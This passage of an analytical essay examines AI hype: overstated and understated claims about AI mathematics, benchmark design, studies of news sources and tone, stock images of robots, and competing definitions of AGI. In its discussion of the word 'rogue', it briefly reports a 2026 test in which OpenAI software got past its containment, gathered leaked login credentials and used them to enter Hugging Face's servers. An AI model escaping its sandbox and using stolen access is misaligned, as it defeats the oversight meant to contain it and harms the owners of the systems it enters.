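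The larger error was to treat slips in a long list of moves as evidence about reasoning in general. Microsoft had drawn a similarly broad conclusion from SuperGLUE, but in its model's favor. The language researcher Samuel Bowman had already called the opposite mistake, understating what models can do, "underclaiming". In July 2025, a month after Apple's paper, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. Apple's researchers had a fair reason for forbidding the models to run code, much as a teacher forbids calculators, but their result is a poor guide to what an agent that can run code can do.

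### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for solutions to those marked "open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* shows how the claim about the results became stronger. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

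Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

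The correction soon went too far as well. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them". But as The Decoder noted, finding a forgotten proof is hard when the relevant papers are scattered and use different terms. Bloom himself described GPT-5's ability to search the literature as "already useful and impressive enough".

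Earlier solutions kept turning up for Erdős problems that AI models had solved. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 397, but the problem had already appeared in a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user with a record of finding earlier solutions looked for one to problem 728 and found nothing. The problem was minor and yielded to known methods, but the proof was new as far as anyone could tell. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and the company asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing the result.

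### Better tests in 2026

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, complained in 2026 that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution already existed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test designed to address most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of 72 hours and $300. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other systems solved none.

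Contamination is a much smaller risk here, since an open problem has no complete published solution to copy, and nobody has to argue about grading. But the score may seriously understate mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result it needs. Reporting that AI fails at 97% of research mathematics would therefore be as careless as Microsoft's milestone.

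The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems that mathematicians have solved without putting the proofs online. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Referees can credit an argument that is hard to formalise in Lean, but their judgments are subjective and people have to repeat the work for each new system.

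The reliability of a private test's scores also depends on who can see the questions. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its earlier FrontierMath test and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Alongside the score, an outside evaluator should say who paid for the test and who has seen the questions.

Some evaluators grade real work rather than a stand-in for it. The Remote Labor Index, for example, uses freelance projects that people had been paid to complete. In 2021, Raji and colleagues similarly recommended testing concrete tasks in a stated setting. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy at identifying irises may be good enough for a botanist, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better.

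## Hype in news coverage and images of AI

Most people learn about a new AI system from news stories, which can easily leave out the conditions under which it was tested. In September 2019 CNN reported on a scientific review under the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The review had found that fewer than 1% of papers on diagnostic AI tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted near the end of the article said the big caveat was that the general standard of evaluation was "shoddy". The picture with the story showed a robot arm shaking a human hand, although the tools were software that finds patterns in medical images.

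Hype can enter news coverage through routine reporting, without anyone lying. A company sends out a press release and perhaps gives a few reporters early access to the product. A reporter on deadline interviews the people the company suggests, an editor wants a short verb for the headline, and a picture editor searches a stock library for "artificial intelligence". Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Mozilla, is quoted in Princeton CITP's *CITP Researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* as saying that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, coverage tends to start from the promises in the release, split into predictions of utopia and apocalypse, and turn to actual effects only after some months.

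Headlines also repeat the industry's vocabulary, including the disputed word "hallucinate", as in one cited by LaCroix and colleagues, "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". Sinha objects to 2026 reports that called agents "rogue" after software in an OpenAI test got past the barriers around it, collected leaked login details and used them to enter Hugging Face's servers. The word hardly exaggerates what happened, since a plain description is about as alarming, but it does draw attention away from the company that ran the test.

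### The eighteen pitfalls

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. It lists recurring faults they found in more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

| Kind of fault | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| False comparison with people | Describing software as acting on its own; pictures of humanoid robots; likening software to human intelligence; likening its performance to human skill |
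| Exaggerated, wrong or untestable claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with electricity or the industrial revolution; unsupported predictions; false claims about what a tool does; misreported studies; grand words for ordinary operations |
| Reliance on interested parties | Treating a company's staff and researchers as neutral; repeating its publicity terms |
| Missing limitations | Leaving limitations out; burying them at the end; presenting them as the view of "skeptics"; ignoring human labour; accuracy figures without explanation; calling a system inscrutable |

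Their fullest example is a 1,500-word New York Times feature from December 2019 about AI in schools, focusing on a marking tool called Bakpax. An accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, identifies 19 problems in the article.

Two of the problems were factual errors. The reporter wrote that the software's "auto-grader teaches itself how to score", but it only compared pupils' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The reporter also wrote that, according to studies, machine-learning systems could raise pupils' performance above that of children with human tutors, but the study cited never mentions machine learning.

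Almost all the information in the article came from company spokespeople, and phrases such as "auto-grade" matched the wording on Bakpax's website. The article mentioned privacy concerns in passing, then quoted the developer's reassurance. It credited online courses with having "freed teachers from lecturing" but did not mention the people who recorded the lectures, or the teachers who wrote and digitised the assignments that Bakpax marked.

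Bakpax shut down in May 2022, which Kapoor and Narayanan call hardly a surprise. But start-ups close for many reasons, and the claim that the software taught itself to mark would have been false even if the company had prospered.

Some of the pitfalls need to be applied more carefully now than in 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an unsupported prediction is a 2021 New York Times article that said chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They were right that the article gave no evidence, but the forecast began to come true within weeks of their checklist. Someone who writes in 2026 that an agent acts without a person supervising each step may be describing it correctly. The objection to calling systems inscrutable is strongest for products such as credit scores, where outsiders can check the decisions against the law without understanding the model's internals. Reporters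 can fairly say that researchers understand only part of how language models work, provided the reporters also name the company that chose to sell them.

Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for faults, so their sample does not show how common those faults are. Researchers who study news coverage have tried to measure how common some of them are by coding every article in a defined sample.

### Who gets quoted

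The first large quantitative studies of AI news coverage came from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises the institute's 2018 study of British media, led by J. Scott Brennen. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

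Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found a stronger tilt towards industry in New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people it mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society organisations. She also noticed that the newspaper called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but described people from technology companies as "AI experts".

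Some quoting of companies is to be expected, since a story about a Microsoft product will quote Microsoft. The more important question is whether the coverage also quotes anyone else. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) offers the best evidence on that. Trained coders read 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They recorded whom each article cited and whether it dwelt more on benefits or costs.

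| Who the article cited | Share of the 208 articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in companies or business | 75% | 51% | 30% |
| Researchers and other experts outside companies | 64% | 43% | 34% |
| Politicians and government officials | 17% | 14% | 63% |
| Former company employees | 15% | 31% | 56% |
| Activists | 4% | 1 article in 8 | 7 articles in 8 |

Citing university researchers affected coverage less than one might expect, partly because many were describing tools they were building themselves. Vicsek and colleagues found the clearest contrast when they sorted articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the product discussed. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of those that also cited others and 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake.

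The topic of a story could account for much of the gap, so the figures don't prove that the choice of sources changed the tone. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company behind it, while one investigating a wrongful arrest may never need to. Journalists also sometimes emphasized costs even when they cited only interested parties. They did so in 38% of such articles in the New York Times, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

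Vicsek and colleagues found little grandiose language in any of the three newspapers. Most articles contained neither hype nor its opposite, and disappointment with AI was more common than hype. Where hype appeared, it was usually limited to one or two sentences linked to someone from the industry. Fifty-three per cent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five of the 208 raised the prospect of massive job losses. The articles all predate ChatGPT, so the findings describe the press in a fairly quiet year for AI.

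Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined coverage since then in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The newspapers most often discussed effects on society and the economy, and they attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. This is reasonable for a technology used by a billion people, but blaming "society" can be as vague as blaming "the algorithm" if the article doesn't name the company that made the decision.

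### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They avoided newspapers with paywalls and collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They collected an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it.

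They then used software to label the kind of situation described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. For example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" counts as a warning, with artists as the speakers. The share of labels for statements, mostly quotations and reported remarks, rose from 2.5% to 3.5%. The share for leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%, and the share for warnings tripled.

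The proportion of articles with at least one label related to danger rose more modestly, from 38% to 45%. Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. The two readers thought AI was the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but references to unspecified AI risks roughly doubled.

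The share of sentences about AI that used human-like language unexpectedly fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, partly because stories about what an image generator "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70 had been popular before the launch. Phrases such as "AI said" became more common, and the total number of sentences with human-like language rose about fivefold because there was so much more coverage. These counts depend heavily on who classifies the sentences. The two readers agreed on only about 60 to 65% of them, and the one trained in computer science saw less anthropomorphism than the one trained in social science.

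Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) reached similarly mixed results in a larger study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which analysed 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of the roughly 9% that focused on language models, 45.5% described the models as doing things, but only 8.8% used words for mental acts such as thinking, and none attributed feelings to them. Only 6% of sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly denied that it could act or think. Some writers used human terms to attack the products, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters".

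News coverage anthropomorphizes AI less than many critics suppose, and experiments on wording have found little effect on readers' opinions. There is better evidence for the complaint that this coverage depends on company sources.

### Whether the news is too positive or too negative

People in the technology industry often make the opposite complaint, that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen thinks the research mostly contradicts them. Saba Rebecca Brause led a review of 30 studies, which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics, although nearly all of those studies predate the boom in generative AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers the period after ChatGPT's release, also found that coverage was optimistic overall, but more reserved about regulation and security.

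News coverage of AI differs by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models to state the moral of each story, reduce it to keywords and classify its tone. The keywords "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" were more typical of North American stories, and "prosperity" and "cooperation" of stories elsewhere. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions.

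Piper and Pearman also classified 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America these had a 41% chance of being negative, so American and Canadian papers, if anything, covered AI less negatively than other subjects. When they allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to five. A weakness of the comparison with non-AI articles is that the prompts in their appendix are about how a story portrays AI, which is an odd question to apply to an article about something else.

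A study of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023 found less hype than critics had claimed. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit concluded that reporters presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who oppose how companies are deploying AI. Measuring whether articles are positive or negative would miss this problem, since a worried article can also treat AI as inevitable.

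Tone is also a poor measure of accuracy. A cheerful report that a model has proved a theorem may be correct, and a hostile report may understate what a system can do. Fear can dominate coverage for a while, as it did after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. To show that coverage is inflated, researchers have to check its claims against the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan did this for Bakpax, but the large studies did not.

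### White robots and glowing brains

Kapoor and Narayanan found a picture of a robot on CNN's medical story and another on a CNN article about investors and software that looks for patterns in financial data. They argue that such pictures falsely suggest to readers that the software has a body.

Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternative pictures, has made the most sustained case against the usual images of AI. Its 2023 guide, by Kanta Dihal and Tania Duarte, draws on workshops and roundtables with more than 100 experts. The usual images include humanoid robots, glowing brains, streams of computer code and versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand. Robots shown without an operator suggest that AI acts alone, and brains made of circuits suggest that it thinks as people do. The images rarely show the people who label data, the company that sells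 the product or the data centres it runs on.

The robots are also usually white in colour and often have the features of white people. Stephen Cave and Dihal argued in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that this reflects an old association of intelligence and power with white people, and leaves people of colour out of the imagined future. Female robots tend to be slender or sexualised, and critics see the same problem in voice assistants designed as obliging women.

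The philosopher Alberto Romele diagnoses the problem differently in *Images of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He agrees that the blue, half-human, half-circuit faces are poor science communication, because they convey arrogance where scientists ought to be modest. But he is more concerned that they present one grand future and leave viewers nothing to disagree about than that they fail to show the real thing. If so, replacing a robot with a photograph of a server would be more accurate but wouldn't make viewers think any more. Romele would keep popular pictures that make people stop and wonder.

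Neither work tested whether different pictures change what readers believe. Workshops can show what experts see in a picture of a white robot, but a reader scrolling past may see only a sign for "technology story". Several pages of reworded text barely changed opinions in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, so one picture may have even less effect. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving people the same article with randomly chosen pictures, then asking whether the product has a body and who controls it. In the meantime, accuracy is reason enough to leave the robot off a story about financial software, though it suits a story about Tesla's Optimus. Editors have alternatives, such as the Better Images of AI collection, which Tech Policy Press used to illustrate Barakat's article.

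### Advice for newsrooms

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, added guidance on AI in August 2023. It advises reporters to beware of far-fetched claims by developers, to check what company representatives say about the power of their products before quoting it, and to avoid wording that gives software human characteristics. In a guide for the Columbia Journalism Review, Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen advise reporters to question the data behind a system and to look into the company's labour practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge collects this guide, the eighteen pitfalls and similar advice in its *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*.

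The most useful of these rules is probably to check a company's claims with someone who has no stake in the product, given what Vicsek and colleagues found about sources. Journalists exposed the editing of Google's Gemini video and the human workers behind Nate by doing their own checking. Both stories took more time than rewriting a press release, and a stylebook can't give journalists that time.

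## The case against artificial general intelligence as a concept and a goal

Asking a disinterested expert about a company's claim only helps if the claim has a definite meaning. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" just after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on Nvidia's chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

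Huang's post can be checked against several published definitions of AGI, and GPT-6 Astra meets some of them and fails others. Critics conclude that the term is too vague to settle anything. Many also think that researchers shouldn't be aiming at AGI at all, a separate claim that is harder to prove.

### One model judged by five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar, since matching people isn't enough and "work" includes nursing and bricklaying. GPT-6 Astra does some desk work better than people, but that is far less than most work.

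The charter's wording became a practical problem when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, because Microsoft's rights covered only pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's later versions. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies' agreement defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They dropped the clause in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of what its technology can do, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, expects Microsoft to profit mainly as a large shareholder.

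The profit threshold gave the contract a number but had very little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. The reported wording also concerned what OpenAI's systems could earn, so the companies might have argued for years over whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to define the term, but they eventually did without it.

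In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring AGI on a scale instead of defining it by a single threshold. Their "Levels of AGI" rates systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for each level. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally outperforming everyone. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

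GPT-6 Astra is therefore at least Emerging AGI. Whether it is Competent depends on which tasks go on the list, which Morris and her colleagues left open. It would do well on a list dominated by programming and examinations. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives an example from early 2026 that counts against a Competent rating: organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom over several days. The scale has also drawn criticism for treating generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who would also grade the breadth of a system's abilities in five steps.

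*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to "match or exceed" the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

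GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for visual processing and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for GPT-6 Astra on their project page. It would probably score higher than GPT-5 but almost certainly below 100%, because its weights stay fixed after training. An agent can save notes and read them later, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, and they distrust tasks that let a system compensate for lacking it.

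Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, think language models already provide the kind of evidence that convinces people that another person has general intelligence. They were writing about models older than GPT-6 Astra, so their conclusion also applies to that model.

| Definition | What it measures | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
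| OpenAI's charter | Doing most economically valuable work better than people | No |
| OpenAI's reported contract with Microsoft | Ability to earn about $100 billion in total profit | Arguable, and the clause has ended |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Performance on most tasks, compared with skilled adults | Emerging AGI, possibly Competent AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No |
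| Chen and colleagues | Broad and strong performance, judged as people judge each other | Yes |

ChatGPT already counted as Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale in 2023, about three years before Huang's post. His claim was therefore true on that scale but false under OpenAI's charter.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The paper also cites a more troubling example, an expert survey in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but respondents did not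 put even odds on the full automation of labour until 2116. Some delay between the two makes sense, but a delay of 69 years suggests that many respondents' answers depended on how the question was worded.

### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case against AGI as a goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The 16 co-authors include Mitchell and Salvaggio as well as two researchers at Google. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

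People who use the same word tend to assume that they want the same thing, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. OpenAI's public charter defined AGI in terms of outperforming people at work, while its reported contract defined it in terms of profit. Researchers now accept that "fair" has several incompatible meanings, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores showed, and can argue openly about which one a court should use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement about AGI, but they want people to be equally open about it, and they credit Morris and her colleagues with doing so.

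Vagueness also makes weak experiments harder to catch, because without a definition of AGI no result can count against a claim of progress towards it. The paper calls this "supercharging bad science" and cites a 2022 study that treated a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The researchers had used a word for a human faculty without checking that they were measuring it. Another fault is exploring first and then writing up the findings as though the experiment had been designed to test them. Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, which admitted to being informal, named no result in advance that would have counted against its title. But the GLUE test, which was presented as a measure of "language understanding", had much the same fault, so giving up the word AGI would remove only one source of the problem.

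The third trap is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Their formula scores an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe therefore gets about a millionth of the weight. Looking after a toddler takes a very long description, so it contributes almost nothing to an agent's measured intelligence. Legg and Hutter had a respectable mathematical reason for preferring simple environments, but their measure is arguably a strange account of intelligence.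 Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar choice when they give hearing, which includes keeping a musical beat, as much weight as reasoning, so a deaf professor would fall short of general intelligence by their standard.

In a goal lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or money, without good scientific or social reasons. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her term for how chips good at parallel calculation happened to favour neural networks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to definitions of AGI based on economic value, and to the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which brings researchers prestige even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. They also mention the decades when the field neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. That history supports their call for variety, but it also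 shows that a research community can be badly wrong about which goals are unrealistic.

Programmers call shortcuts that cause extra work later "technical debt". Generality debt similarly means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. A hospital that buys a general chatbot still has to find out whether it can summarise a patient's notes safely, because the seller has not done that work. These decisions are easier to put off because "general" has so many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and performance that people find surprising. Bender distinguishes two, coping with unfamiliar data and matching a person's flexibility. Another is the ability of one system to do many different jobs, as GPT-6 does. People can easily present evidence of one kind of generality as evidence of another.

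Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in a 2024 article in *First Monday* that engineers can test a bridge or a drug under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can do that for a system advertised as working in any environment. This is a good argument against certifying such a system as safe for everything, but a weaker one against building it, since a buyer can test a general system on the job it will do.

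The last trap is normalised exclusion, which leaves affected people and other disciplines out of decisions about research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, a fault that companies had still not properly fixed eight years later. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because developers who expect a model to become expert in everything see less reason to consult experts, and because even leading universities lack the computing power to compete. Bender said in her February lecture that sellers can dismiss a teacher's or translator's objections as an attempt to protect a job, while seeming to have less at stake themselves because their product is supposedly general. Hendrycks and colleagues did somewhat better at including other disciplines, since their co-author Kevin McGrew is one of the psychologists who developed the theory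 they use.

The paper is an argument that talk of AGI does damage, but it doesn't measure how much. Most of its examples would be faults even if the field used a different slogan. The traps describe the companies' public claims better than the daily work of their engineers, who mostly pursue narrower targets, such as a higher score on a coding test.

### What the critics would put in its place

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically. They want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, and to spread its computing power more evenly among them. They also want more disciplines and communities to help choose the goals, including people who label data and people affected by the products. If the field insists on a single overarching aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

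Some people who expect far more from AI than the critics do also support the call for specific goals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before his definition of AGI appeared, calls the term "not very useful". It recommends tracking AI's capacity for sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Todd would likewise track AI that can automate coding, or do most remote work at a skilled worker's cost or less. Each of these abilities is hard to measure, but specific enough that people can tell what they disagree about.

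Spreading computing power more evenly would be harder than changing what research conferences reward, because companies own most of it and their investors expect a return. Researchers control their own conferences, but they have no authority over what companies such as OpenAI train.

"Benefiting human beings" has the same defect that critics find in AGI. Everybody favours it, but people disagree deeply about what it requires. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by asking for democratic ways to settle such disagreements, which would take much longer than writing a definition.

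### The history of the goal

Gebru and Torres also ask why so many people assume AGI is desirable. They trace the goal to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. In their account, these movements inherited much from the Anglo-American eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes persist among people who want to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid being held to account.

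The historical links are real, but they can't show that the goal is bad. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which critics of AI use all the time. The history matters most where current work still relies on an old assumption, such as the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Many researchers who want AGI have no connection with any of these movements and mainly want a very useful or very profitable machine.

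### Narayanan and Kapoor on milestones

In their May 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor ask what anyone would do differently on learning that AGI had arrived. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Witnesses to the first nuclear test in 1945 could see at once that it had worked, and the test immediately changed what a government could do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such event would mark the arrival of AGI.

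If AGI means a set of abilities, companies would still need years to find uses for it, redesign jobs and satisfy regulators. If it means an economic transformation, people could date it only afterwards, as historians date the industrial revolution. Either way, an announcement that AGI has arrived gives a business or a government nothing to act on. A hospital manager who believed Huang's post, for example, would have learned nothing about whether to buy GPT-6 Astra.

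The argument is weakest for AI research itself, because a laboratory that builds a better research assistant can start using it immediately. Todd thinks AI that automates this research might lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. Even so, the event to watch for would be the automation of AI research, which is a narrower and more useful concept than AGI.

### What AI researchers said when asked

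In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Given a choice of priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms existed.

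The 76% figure concerns only one route to AGI, though critics often cite it as though the field had rejected AGI itself. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what AGI means and which approaches count as current. Laboratories have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on models that use tools, and two respondents who agreed in 2025 could now disagree about whether that was scaling up or something new. In the question about priorities, respondents had to choose between aims that many would happily combine. Still, the survey shows that most of these researchers wanted neither a race to AGI nor a ban on working towards it.

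### The case that general intelligence is here

The best reply to the charge that AGI is meaningless is to define it reasonably and show that something meets the definition. Chen and colleagues at the University of California San Diego start by listing what general intelligence doesn't require. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, the list includes perfection, mastery of every task, human-like thinking and superhuman abilities. No person is good at everything, but people still regard one another as generally intelligent.

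Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they can point to a March 2025 experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The next tier requires olympiad gold-medal performance, expert problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that very few people reach the third.

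They also respond to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people misremember, and to the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. (Bender, as an earlier section described, objects to using disabled people as the example.) They argue that companies have confused matters by demanding reliability and profit, which nobody requires of a person before calling them intelligent.

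This is a strong case against the claim that nothing about current systems is general. But it assumes, as readings of exam scores often do, that abilities occur together in AI systems as they do in people. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost always remember next month what a colleague taught them today. A language model can win the medal without that ability, a difference an employer would notice within a week. Hendrycks and colleagues include storing new long-term memories among their ten abilities, so a model that can't do it can't score 100%, whereas Chen and colleagues don't expect an intelligence to have every ability that people have.

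*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues' comment in *Nature*, argues that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and asks the wrong question. The slip matters because "AGI" also carries expectations about profits and replaced workers, which Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside. A reader who sees in *Nature* that AGI is here may well expect the profits and replaced workers too.

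An older version of the argument still holds up fairly well. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared language models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was far less capable than later computers, but it already had the essential property of being programmable for any purpose. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought generality should be measured on a scorecard with many dimensions rather than as a yes or no. On that view, most progress since 2023 has been improvement in a kind of system that already existed.

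### Whether a vague goal can still be useful

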